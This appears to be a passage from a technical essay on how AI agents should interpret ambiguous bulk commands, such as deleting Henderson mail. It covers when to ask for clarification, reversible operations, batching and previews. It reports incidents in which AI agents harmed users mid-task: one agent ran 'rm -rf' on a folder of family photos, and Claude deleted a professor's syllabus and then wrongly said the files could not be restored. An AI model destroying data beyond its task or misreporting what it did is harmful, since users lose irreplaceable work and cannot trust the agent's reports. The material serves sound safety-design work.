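| Asks | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the user can recover the messages, the agent should move A to the trash, which is slightly better than asking. If deletion is permanent, it should ask, because acting on A would then have a loss of 106.8, much worse than even doing nothing.

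Reading D, the misheard name, accounts for 90.5 of the 106.8 expected loss from acting on A. If the agent leaves D off its list and scales up the other three probabilities to sum to 1, the expected loss falls to about 17.2, even when deletion is permanent, because A, B and C all include the same 180 messages. The agent would then erase those messages without asking. The 5% chance of a misheard name is therefore enough by itself to make asking worthwhile, and even a chance of about 1 in 630 would be enough.

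The threshold formula leads to the same decision. The 180 messages have a 95% chance of being ones the user wants gone. That is above the threshold p\* for moving a message to the trash, which is 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%, but below the threshold for erasing it, which is 10 / 10.1, or 99%.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this kind for agents that use language models. A model proposes several things the user might want and gives each a weight. It then simulates how a user who wanted each thing would answer a question, and estimates how good the agent's best action would be after each answer. The agent asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

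On a test of planning household tasks, this agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Always asking scored around 6 points lower than following the rule. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Value of Information* for a related method on four kinds of task, including flight booking. That method matched the best hand-tuned alternatives or beat them, by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions carried a high penalty.

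When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct an agent's answers with little effort, asking first often had no benefit under their method. This supports acting without asking and letting the user object, but only if the user can see what went wrong. A user can see a wrong answer on the screen, but someone who only hears "done" after a bulk deletion can't tell whether the agent deleted the wrong items.

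### If the probabilities are wrong

These calculations depend on a language model's probability estimates, which can be poor. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compared GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions with how often it succeeded. The model was overconfident on all five tests, with average gaps ranging from 24 to 66 percentage points. Those figures concern actions, but there is no obvious reason to expect a model to be much better at judging what a user meant.

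Inaccurate probability estimates matter less when one kind of mistake is far worse than the others. If deletion is permanent, the agent should ask for clarification at either a 1% or a 20% chance of a mishearing. The exact penalty for an erased message, set at 10, hardly matters either, since any value above about 0.36 leads to the same decision. A developer could reasonably skip the calculation and have the agent ask before every permanent bulk deletion where the command has more than one plausible reading.

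With the trash, the decision is close enough that an error in the agent's probabilities could change it. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.3 for A and 0.45 for C, with B and D as before. Acting on A then has an expected loss of 27.8, so the agent should have asked. But that is only 7.8 more than the expected loss from asking.

### If the right reading is not on the list

Omitting a possible meaning is a more serious problem, because the agent can't recover it by searching or weighing. Liang and colleagues had two models propose up to four queries for each of 155 ambiguous questions. GPT Sol's queries missed 62 of the 208 reference results. Some of these misses came from SQL errors, such as returning the wrong columns, rather than from overlooking a meaning.

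In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could find the plausible readings of an ambiguous request unaided, counting only readings it could answer correctly once someone had spelled them out. When they asked GPT-5.5 once for all the plausible answers, it gave exactly the right set for only 11.5% of 96 ambiguous database requests. Their method has the model restate each answer as an unambiguous question and keeps the answer only if the model reliably gives it again in response to that question. This raised the figure to 12.5%. The check can remove far-fetched readings, but it can't add any that the model missed.

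The Henderson list is also missing a reading. It includes "everything in the folder" and "old messages anywhere", but not "everything anywhere that mentions Henderson". This omission is fairly harmless if the agent acts on A, because the missing reading includes all of A's 180 messages. It is more dangerous to omit a reading that shares nothing with the others, such as a misheard name or a second client called Henderson whose mail is somewhere else. If the chance of such a reading is more than about 1 in 630, the agent should ask before it erases anything.

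The question should also let the user reject all the options, for example by ending with "or did you mean something else?" Otherwise, a user who wants none of them may choose the closest one.

### Choosing the question

One way to choose a question is to ask whichever one should leave the least uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the readings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is:

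H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

It is zero when one reading is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

For the four Henderson readings, the entropy H is 1.68 bits. If the agent asks, "Only the old messages in the Henderson folder?", there is a 0.5 chance the user says yes, which leaves only A and an entropy of 0. If the user says no, the probabilities become 0.4 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.1 for D, with an entropy of 1.36 bits. The average entropy after the answer is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.36 = 0.68 bits, so the gain is 1.68 − 0.68 = 1 bit.

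In *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this measure to choose questions about database requests. They tested it on 290 requests for which the model gave its best query a probability below 0.7. The final query returned the right result 76.6% of the time, a modest improvement on the 70.1% achieved when the program chose its questions at random.

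Information gain also does not account for how serious a mistake would be, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out. The table compares information gain with how much each answer would lower the expected cost, before subtracting the cost of asking. The table assumes that a user who meant Anderson would answer "no" to the second and third questions.

| Question | Gain in bits | Saving if the mail goes to the trash | Saving if deletion is permanent |
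|---|---|---|---|
| "Henderson or Anderson?" | 0.29 | 2.3 | 17.6 |
| "Also the 460 messages outside the folder?" | 0.81 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| "Only the old messages in the Henderson folder?" | 1.00 | 0 | 9.0 |
| "Which of these four?" | 1.68 | 18.6 | 33.9 |

Before a permanent deletion, the less information one of the three two-way questions gives, the more it helps. "Henderson or Anderson?" gives the least information but helps the most, because it rules out the one disastrous mistake. The third question gives the most information, but it doesn't help if the messages are only being moved to the trash. Even if the user says no, there is still a 90% chance that those 180 messages should go, so the agent would trash them either way. The answer would help only if the agent asked a follow-up question.

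None of the three saves as much as 20, the assumed burden of a question that settles everything, but a two-way question should be easier to answer than a choice of four. On a screen, the agent can show all four readings with their counts. Over the phone, four options with numbers are hard to remember, so the agent might instead ask, "Just the 180 old messages in the Henderson folder, or the 460 elsewhere too?" This separates A from C, the two most likely readings, and gives a user who said "Anderson" a chance to notice the wrong name.

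### Training and prompting agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when a request is unclear does not reliably limit its questions to unclear requests. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried several approaches with the small model Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. One prompt made it ask for clarification every time. Another let it choose, and it asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous questions and 41.0% of the clear ones, so users could not tell from being asked whether their question was ambiguous.

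They then trained the model with two extra rewards. The first depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer, so a vague clarifying question gets little reward. The second is a bonus for asking for clarification when the user's question is ambiguous, with an equal penalty for not asking when it is ambiguous or for asking when it is clear. After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones.

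That is a large improvement, but it would still annoy people. Only about 16% of the questions in that collection are ambiguous. In a thousand questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Bulk commands may be ambiguous more often, but whatever the rate, an agent that first compares which items each interpretation would affect could avoid many of the unnecessary questions.

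Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model that only asks questions for an agent. The model was rewarded according to how much the user's answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. The simulated user in training revealed details only in reply to specific questions, because if it had volunteered them, the model could have earned a reward by asking anything at all.

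Across five agents doing typed customer-service tasks, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. With one of those agents, training cut questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions and found that success peaked at a moderate limit. Above that limit, the extra conversation seemed to distract the agent.

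Their model asks questions after the agent has seen the result of a tool call. This works well when a search finds too much or too little, but it is too late for a deletion. An agent that handles bulk commands would therefore need to consult such a model between the search and the first change.

Matsnev used only prompting. Before each action, the agent rates how incomplete the user's request is, separately from how confident it is in the action, and it must ask if the first rating reaches 0.5. Using two ratings helps to distinguish a hard task from an unclear one. In two tests where half the tasks lacked a detail, this method detected incomplete requests better than a single confidence score did for most of the five models. However, average task success across all the models and tests was slightly lower, at 27.0% compared with 28.6% for the simplest prompt, apparently because agents spent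 their effort debating whether the request was complete.

The best threshold varied between models. On household tasks with a threshold of 0.25, GPT-5.1 detected 62% of the incomplete requests. At 0.75, it detected fewer than 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2 did best at that setting. A developer who switches models would have to test the threshold again.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased, so more reasoning does not replace guidance on when and what to ask.

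### What a question costs the user

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three drawbacks of asking the user a question during a long task. The question interrupts the user, it delays the work until they reply, and too many questions make them trust the agent less.

They tested whether an agent takes these burdens on the user into account, but didn't measure the burdens themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 tasks with missing details, three times each, under different descriptions of the user. When the prompt described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and scored an average of 16.7 points higher than it did without questions. When the prompt described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The 142 additional questions therefore added about half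 as many points each, on average, as the first 124. The agent also asked most often about details it needed and least often about those it could work out. These results suggest that telling an agent how busy the user is can be a practical way to control how readily it asks.

How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites two older studies of people working on tasks. Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that the timing of an interruption affects how the task turns out, and Mark and colleagues measured the harm from badly timed interruptions in 2008.

 

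*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that the theories behind the cost rule also predict that a question's value depends on when the agent asks it.

Right after a bulk command is a good time for the agent to ask a question, because the user is still thinking about the Henderson project and expects a reply. The interruption is slight if the agent searches first and asks within a few seconds. If it starts on other work and asks ten minutes later, the user may be in a meeting and may not remember the exact words.

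Users also find the tenth question in a day more tiresome than the first, and their answer to it is less useful, because people who get too many requests for approval start to agree without listening. A fixed penalty of 20 for each question is therefore too simple. An agent could raise the penalty with each question it asks, and ask fewer questions by remembering answers, such as what this user means by "old". It should still mention a remembered answer when it uses one, since "old" may mean something different for receipts than for a project.

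Guessing is no safer when users are tired. If fatigue raises the loss assigned to a question from 20 to 40, the option with the lowest loss before a permanent deletion is to do nothing, at 33.9. Erasing A without asking still has a loss of 106.8.

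## Acting conservatively with fewer items and reversible steps

When a user is too busy to answer questions, doing nothing avoids a bad deletion but leaves behind everything the user wanted gone. An agent can often do better by acting conservatively, which can mean changing only the core items, replacing the operation with a reversible one, or doing a small first batch and reporting back. These methods guard against different mistakes, and an agent can combine them.

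### Changing only the core items

The agent acts on the core items and leaves the contested ones alone. For readings A, B and C of the Henderson command, it deletes the 180 old messages in the Henderson folder. The table shows the result under each reading.

| User meant | Rightly deleted | Still to delete | Wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 180 | 240 | 0 |
| C | 180 | 460 | 0 |
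| D | 0 | 95 | 180 |

As long as the recogniser got the name right, the agent deletes nothing it shouldn't. But once D is on its list, the core is empty, so the agent has nothing to act on.

Adding a reading can never enlarge the core, so an agent that considers more possible errors tends to act on fewer items. Instead of requiring that an item appear in every reading, the agent can consider how likely the user is to want it gone. With the probabilities used earlier, that likelihood was 95% for the 180 messages, which is enough to justify moving them to the trash but not deleting them permanently. The agent can also ask only about the name, since the answer "Henderson" would restore the core.

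The core can also be a set that nobody would ask for. In "delete the big videos", "big" may refer to file size or running time, so the core contains only the videos that are both large and long. If the agent deletes only those, a user who wanted disk space still has the short videos with large files, and a user who wanted to remove long recordings still has the ones with small files. Neither could easily tell from the remaining videos what rule the agent had followed.

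### Replacing the operation

With this method, the agent chooses a reading as usual but carries it out with an operation the user can reverse. For example, it moves mail to the trash instead of erasing it, or suspends an account instead of closing it. The method still works when the core is empty. If the agent moves the 180 messages of A to the trash but the user had said "Anderson", the user can move them all back.

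A milder operation also protects against mistakes unrelated to the user's wording. Futurism reported that a developer, Nick Davidov, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to "organize" his wife's desktop. The agent's script ran "rm -rf", which permanently deletes a folder and its contents, on a folder it took to be empty. The folder held nearly two decades of family photos. The usual command for removing an empty folder, "rmdir", fails if the folder contains anything, so it would have returned an error and left the photos in place.

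A substituted operation can be harder to undo than it looks. If the trash already held 300 messages the user had deleted on purpose, restoring everything would bring those back too. Archiving can be even harder to undo, because a newly archived message looks like the thousands already there. The agent should therefore save a list of the messages, with each one's folder and labels, before it moves anything.

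Sometimes the user wants an operation because it is irreversible. Someone who promised to destroy a former client's records has not kept that promise if the records stay in the trash for another 30 days. If the user says "permanently delete", the agent may have good reason to check first, but it shouldn't move the items to the trash instead and then say "done".

An agent may also be careless about which items to include because the user can reverse the action. If it moves all 640 messages of C to the trash when the user meant A, the user has to notice and recover 460 messages before the trash empties.

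### Doing a small first batch

To work in batches, an agent needs an interpretation of the command, an order for the items and a batch size. It might move the 20 oldest messages in a folder to the trash and then report, "I've started with the 20 oldest messages in the Henderson folder. Shall I do the other 160?" If the user had said "Anderson", the agent has moved 20 messages by mistake instead of 180, and hearing the folder's name gives the user a chance to catch the error.

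However, a "yes" to that question does little to help the agent choose between A, B and C, because the 20 oldest messages in the folder belong to all three, which also makes them the safest batch. A random batch from the 640 messages in C would be more informative. About 14 of its 20 messages would come from outside the folder, and a user who meant A would probably notice, but by then those 14 messages would already be in the trash by mistake.

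Small batches can also easily miss rare exceptions. If 3 of the 180 messages contain signed contracts, a random batch of 20 has about a 70% chance of containing none of them. The user could inspect every message in the batch, approve the rest, and still lose the contracts.

Batches are most useful for operations that have no reversible substitute. If a user says "email everyone on the Henderson list that the meeting has moved" and the list has 400 people, the agent can't take the message back, but it can limit a mistake to five people by emailing them first. Batches don't suit changes that have to happen all at once. For instance, moving half of a website's files to a new folder may break the site until the rest are moved.

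All the batches should come from one saved list, since a fresh search for "the 20 oldest" could pick up new or restored messages.

### The case for acting first

Suppose the user gives the Henderson command while driving. The agent moves the 180 core messages to the trash and says, "I've moved 180 old messages from the Henderson folder to the trash. I left 240 newer ones there, and 460 old ones elsewhere that mention Henderson." A user who meant A has nothing more to do, and one who meant B or C can ask for the rest right away or that evening.

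This gives the user information they can ignore instead of a question they must answer. The work is also not wasted, since a user who meant B or C would have wanted those 180 messages gone anyway. The agent can delete the remaining messages just as easily next week, but it may be unable to restore messages it has erased. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often brought no benefit when users could easily correct the result, which also favours this approach.

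The argument for acting conservatively is strong when the unfinished part of the task can safely wait, the user can reverse the finished part, and the user knows where the agent stopped. Many bulk commands meet all three conditions, but for some, the unfinished part can't safely wait.

### When fewer changes are not safer

Suppose a user tells an agent to "revoke access for all former staff" at a company where 28 former employees and 12 former contractors still have accounts. The command clearly covers the 28 employees, but it may not cover the contractors. If the agent revokes access only for the employees, the 12 contractors can still open the company's files, and any one of them could leak them.

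Like PIQUE's rule of least disruption, a preference for fewer items is based on the assumption that any change could cause a loss. That suits deletion, because a message the agent leaves alone is safe. With access rights, the danger comes from the accounts the agent leaves alone, so the cautious course may be to suspend all 40 accounts and then ask about the contractors. But one of the contractors may have come back last week and will be unable to work until someone restores their access.

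Commands with exceptions cause a different problem, because an agent that reads an exception narrowly deletes more. Suppose a folder has 200 files, with 12 contracts in a subfolder called Contracts and nine more elsewhere. If the user says "delete everything except the contracts", an agent that keeps only the subfolder deletes 188 files, while one that keeps every contract deletes 179.

Core-only action handles this case correctly if the agent compares the files each reading would delete rather than the wording. Both readings would delete the same 179 files, so those are the core, and the nine scattered contracts are contested. The agent has to work out what each reading would do before it can tell which is cautious.

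### Reporting what is left

An agent that acts only on the core and then just says "done" may mislead the user more than one that does nothing. A user who meant C will assume that all 640 messages are gone, when 460 are still in the mailbox. The leftover messages may only be untidy, but they matter if the user is about to hand the account to a colleague who shouldn't see the Henderson correspondence. In the former staff example, the user would think the job was finished while 12 accounts remained open.

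The agent should tell the user what it changed, what it left and how to reverse the change. "I left 700 messages" would be accurate but not very helpful, because the user can't tell that the messages fall into two groups. "I left the newer messages in the folder and the old ones outside it" is easier to act on. If the mail will disappear from the trash after 30 days, the agent should say so too.

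A spoken report is easy to miss, so the agent should also leave a written one where the user will find it. The agent shouldn't take the user's silence as permission to delete the rest.

### What makes an action reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Moving the Henderson messages to the user's own trash meets all three requirements for as long as the messages stay there. Erasing 180 messages and keeping only a log of their subject lines fails the first, because the log doesn't contain the messages themselves.

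Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Searching for Henderson mail | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded state | Moving messages to the trash | Act, then tell the user |
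| Compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Revoking access | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending a message to a client | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The scheme classifies changes to access rights as "hard to recover", so an agent following it would ask before suspending the 40 accounts, even if an administrator could switch them back on in a minute.

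Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, their draft labels marked 115 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change. Developers can also label their own tools, for example as destructive. A simple translation of those labels into the five classes disagreed with the draft for 118 of 481 tools. A developer would do well to test whether an action can be undone before relying on either kind of label.

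Most mail programs use soft deletion, which hides an item and keeps it for a set retention period. If an agent trashes a Henderson invoice in December and the user needs it for a tax return in April, a 30-day trash will already have deleted it. A routine command such as "empty the trash" can also end the period early and make the earlier mistake permanent.

Version history keeps earlier contents of a file, so it can reverse an edit as well as a deletion. But restoring an old version can erase work done on the file since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files in which an agent made an edit and then a person made another. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the person's edit every time. A method that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and did not undo the agent's edit when they were on the same line. Similarly, if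 an agent archives 640 messages in the morning and the user notices in the afternoon, the agent should move those 640 back, because restoring the whole mailbox to its morning state would lose the mail that arrived in between.

Even closing a browser tab may be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi typed unsaved text into a plain text box, closed the tab and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text typed in an editor with formatting. An agent that follows the command "Close all my old tabs" could therefore lose unsaved text in many tabs at once.

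A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) treats each tool call an agent makes as a transaction, so if a call fails, the system returns to its state before the call. This prevents half-finished changes, but not wrong ones. If an agent chooses reading C when the user meant A, the call succeeds and all 640 deletions take effect.

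Giving the agent a copy to work on offers more protection. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that clones a programmer's files in 0.7 to 6.3 milliseconds. It is this fast because the copy shares all unchanged data with the original. The agent can edit and delete freely in the copy, and by default the system asks for approval only before merging the agent's changes into the real files. A mailbox on someone else's server is harder to copy this way, but an agent could get some of the benefit by listing its changes before making them.

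Some actions have no exact reverse, so a program has to offset them with another action. In 1987, database researchers described the "saga", a long series of steps that each have a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) summarises how recent systems apply the idea to agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that records the actions taken and reverses them.

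A compensating action may not undo all the effects of the original. Suppose a user says "archive the receipts and forward them to my accountant", and the agent picks the wrong messages. It can move the messages back from the archive, but it can only ask the accountant to ignore the forwarded ones, which the accountant may already have read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore count intentional delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Cancelled meetings are harder to classify. An agent that wrongly clears a user's Friday can put the meetings back in the calendar, but the other attendees may already have made new plans.

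### How well agents undo their own mistakes

An agent that has made a mistake may not try to reverse it. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. They started the agents in a state where something had gone wrong and checked whether the agents restored the earlier state. Because a hidden setting could still differ when the screenshots matched, the researchers also replayed the remaining steps of a successful run to see whether those steps still worked.

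The agents rarely tried to restore the earlier state when left to continue on their own. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the test, restored it less than 1% of the time on average. When the researchers told the agents to recover and showed them the target state, success rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across all the models, but even the best remained far from reliable. Adding a recovery step to whole tasks moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA-32B from 54.9% to 51.6%, but these differences are small relative to the variation between runs. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026. Still, it seems wiser to use a restore function built into the mail program than to rely on the agent to undo its changes.

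Interruptions can also lead to repeated actions. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a service that carries out a request but whose confirmation never reaches the agent. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 79% of the tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation went missing and the system tried again, they recovered in only 21.5% of the cases they could normally handle, and 58.4% of all trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. When the service recognised and ignored repeated requests, recovery rose to 97.2%.

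A bulk command can have the same fault. Suppose an agent asks a mail program to trash the 50 oldest messages in a folder and the confirmation gets lost. If the agent repeats the request, the program trashes the next 50. Repeating the request would do no harm if it identified the 50 messages individually.

Recovering from changes interrupted partway through was even harder. On four multi-step tasks, three of the recovery methods never succeeded. A fourth, which checked the service's state before retrying, succeeded 25.9% of the time, with all its successes on one task. Recovery is easier for an agent that stops after trashing 90 of 180 messages, as long as it kept the original list and can check which messages have already moved.

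The agent's own record must also match the mailbox. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always return an agent's context (the text it is working from) to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the world. If a program rolls back the context without restoring the mail, the agent no longer knows that it deleted anything. If the user restores the mail without telling the agent, the agent may later report that the messages are gone. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the context and the agent's working environment together, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

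### The deletion of William Baude's course files

Law professor William Baude lost his course files when Claude was given the task of renumbering pages in an old set of notes. His case shows how much can depend on a copy that the agent didn't make. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) quotes Baude's post on X, in which he says the deletion happened "while I was at lunch". Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) dates the post to 5 November.

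Baude came back to a message from Claude admitting it had deleted the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and lecture notes from 2023. It had found one wrong page reference but hadn't edited the notes. In PC Format's translation, Claude also said the files could not be restored. According to Al Watan, Claude suggested trying Dropbox, and Baude recovered everything that way. The reports don't mention which Dropbox feature Baude used, but it may have been version history or the deleted files folder.

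Baude's request named the notes and the change to make, so it was not a vague bulk command. No reasonable reading of it includes deleting a syllabus. Comparing readings or acting only on core items would therefore not have prevented Claude's mistake. Claude could have asked which notes to update, received a perfect answer, and still deleted the syllabus.

Reversible operations protect against both this kind of mistake and misunderstandings. But Baude relied on a service that kept copies of the files after Claude deleted them, and an agent with permission to erase those copies could have removed them too. An agent that can delete a user's files should therefore not have permission to delete the backups.

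## Previews and confirmation of bulk actions

A preview lets the user catch a mistake before a bulk action runs, whereas backups help only after someone notices that it went wrong. A preview can also replace a clarifying question. If the agent leans towards one interpretation of a command, it can describe what it would move to the trash, and a user who meant something else can object.

### What a useful preview contains

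Suppose the agent takes "old" to mean more than a year old. On a screen, its preview of reading A might look like this:

| Part | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Operation | Move to the trash |
| Count | 180 of the 420 messages in the Henderson folder |
| Rule | Received before 5 December 2025 |
| Left alone | 240 newer messages in the folder; 460 old ones elsewhere that mention Henderson |
| Undo | Restore from the trash within 30 days |
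| To inspect | Ten messages, with a link to the full list |

The count is the easiest part of a preview to produce, but it is less informative than it looks. Few people know how many messages they have about a project, so "640 messages" may sound just as reasonable as "180 messages". Including the total, as in "180 of the 420 messages in the folder", is better because a user who wanted to delete the whole folder can see that most of it would stay.

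The rule shown in the preview has to be more exact than the spoken command, so that users aren't just agreeing to their own vague wording. The program should generate the rule from the tool call, as REMIT did with database queries. If the agent writes it from memory, the preview could describe one action while the call carries out another.

"Move to the trash" is clearer than "delete", which has two meanings. This wording and the line about undoing let users judge how carefully to check the rest.

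### Choosing which messages to show

Hardly anyone will look through 640 messages before deleting them, so the agent has to choose a few. The simplest method is to pick them at random. Suppose the agent has chosen reading C, and w of the 640 messages are ones the user wants to keep. The chance that a random ten contains none of them is:

P(miss) = (640 − w)/640 × (639 − w)/639 × ... × (631 − w)/631

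If 20 of the 640 messages are wrong, the chance that a preview of 10 shows only messages the user wants gone is 620/640 × 619/639 × ... × 611/631, or about 0.726. Each fraction is the chance that the next message shown is one of these, given that all the earlier ones were.

| Wrong messages among the 640 | Chance that a random ten shows none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 92.4% |
| 20 | 72.6% |
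| 100 | 18.0% |
| 460 | About 1 in 390,000 |

The last row covers the case where the user meant A. About seven of the ten messages would then come from outside the Henderson folder, so the preview should show where each message is. A random sample, like a random first batch, is likely to reveal that the agent misread the command, but it can easily miss a few exceptions. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong message, the user would have to inspect 88 messages if 20 were wrong, and 288 if five were.

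An agent can choose better examples for a preview if it knows where mistakes are likely. With a vague word like "old", they are most likely near the cut-off, so the agent can show the newest message it would remove and the oldest it would keep. If both are on the right side, the cut-off is probably fine for everything further away. But this check won't catch an old message that the user may still need, such as a signed contract from 2019.

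An agent can check whether it chose the right reading of a command by showing the user messages that another reading would treat differently. If it chose reading C, for example, it could show two old messages from outside the folder, which a user who meant reading A would want to keep. This takes very little of the user's time, but it only tests readings that the agent has thought of.

The agent can also look for unusual messages, such as the only one with a star or the only one from a law firm. This gives the agent the best chance of catching a rare exception that a random sample would miss. It doesn't help when most of the set is wrong, because the wrong messages are then the typical ones. This happens in reading C, where the 460 messages outside the folder outnumber the 180 inside it.

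These methods catch different mistakes, so a preview of ten messages could include some chosen by each. A few should still be chosen at random, because random selection doesn't depend on the agent correctly predicting its own mistakes.

Almost all of the messages in this preview are ones the agent plans to delete, so the user can't use them to spot messages it overlooked. The exception is the message just past the cut-off. The agent could also preview other near misses, such as old mail that spells the name "Hendersen".

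### Experiments with find and replace

Text editors have long had the same problem. A user who wants to change a word throughout a document can approve each match separately or replace them all at once. In *Cluster-Based Find and Replace*, Miller and Marshall (2004) argued that both methods lead to errors. Bored users start pressing "Yes" without thinking, while "Replace All" changes every match, including those the user didn't foresee. Miller and Marshall cite "eLabourated", from a Wall Street Journal article that also mentioned the British Labour Party, and "arjpgicial turf", from a website that had apparently switched its images from TIFF to JPEG.

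Miller and Brad Myers had already published one remedy in 2001. Their method highlights outliers, meaning matches that differ from the rest of a selection and are therefore more likely to be mistakes. It substantially reduced errors in their user study.

Miller and Marshall used nearly the same algorithm to sort all the matches into groups. The program gives each match a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it starts with a capital letter or comes just before a number. Matches with identical features go into the same group, and the user can replace a whole group at once or open it and choose individual matches.

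They tested this with 16 people who were used to word processors. Each person did two tasks with the groups and two with an ordinary find-and-replace window. In the calendar task, for example, participants had to change "M" to "Monday" in exam dates but not in people's initials. In the table, an error means that a participant said a task was finished while the document still contained a mistake. The times are medians and include fixing those mistakes.

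| Task | Errors, ordinary | Errors, grouped | Time, ordinary | Time, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "M" to "Monday" in exam dates | 71% | 13% | 8:29 | 2:58 |
| "?" to the right quotation mark or apostrophe | 25% | 38% | 4:27 | 10:05 |
| "figure*" to "figure", except in certain commands | 50% | 38% | 4:43 | 3:29 |
| "labor" to "labour", but not in "elaborate" | 63% | 63% | 4:57 | 5:21 |

Each percentage comes from only seven or eight people. Grouping made the calendar task faster and more accurate and the punctuation task slower, but no other differences were statistically significant. Grouping reduced the 97 matches in the calendar task to 11 groups. In the punctuation task, people had to read the whole sentence to decide, and the list of matches didn't show enough of it.

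Participants declared 28 of the 63 tasks in the table finished with errors still in them, even though they had been told to be accurate and could see the text. A user's approval of a preview is therefore fairly weak evidence that the preview is right.

An early version of the program described each group by its features, such as "just before Punctuation". People found these descriptions unreadable and opened the groups to look at the matches instead. An agent could sort the 180 Henderson messages into groups such as meeting invitations and delivery notices, but it should show some messages from each group as well as the label.

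Early versions also had a button for removing a match from the list without changing it. Nobody used it, and some people thought it might delete the text from the document. "Remove" would be even more confusing in a preview of a deletion, where it could mean removing a message from the list or from the mailbox, so "Keep this message" is a clearer label.

Nearly everyone wanted to get the whole selection right before replacing anything, even though the program let them work through one group at a time. For someone at a screen, this favours an editable preview over a series of small batches.

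### A preview in two sentences

Reading out a list is impractical. At three seconds per subject line, the 180 messages of A would take nine minutes and the 640 of C would take 32. A spoken preview therefore has to describe the set, and the listener can't go back to check a detail.

A first attempt for the Henderson command might be:

"I found 180 messages over a year old in the Henderson folder. I can move them to the trash, where they'd stay for 30 days. I'd leave the 240 newer messages in the folder and the 460 old ones elsewhere that mention Henderson. Shall I go ahead?"

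This is accurate, but it contains four numbers besides the age limit, and few people would remember them all. The listener doesn't need to know how many messages would stay, only which kinds. A better version is:

"I'd move 180 messages to the trash, everything in the Henderson folder that's over a year old, and you'd have 30 days to get them back. I'd keep the newer messages in that folder and the old Henderson mail elsewhere. Is that right?"

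This takes about 17 seconds. Someone who meant B will notice that the newer messages would stay, and someone who meant C will notice that the mail in other places would stay. Like any spoken confirmation, it is least effective against D. If the mailbox has both a Henderson and an Anderson folder, the agent can say "the Henderson folder, not Anderson" in the first sentence.

If the agent moves the messages to the trash without asking first, it can give the same description afterwards, in the past tense.

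*Data Vocalization with CiceroDB* (Trummer, 2019) describes a database system that speaks its results. The system describes the data in general terms from samples and keeps processing while it talks, which shortens the wait. An agent could likewise start describing the matching emails while it finishes searching a large mailbox. It would still need the complete list before accepting a "yes" to deleting them, because a sample doesn't identify every email that would be deleted.

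### When to move to a screen

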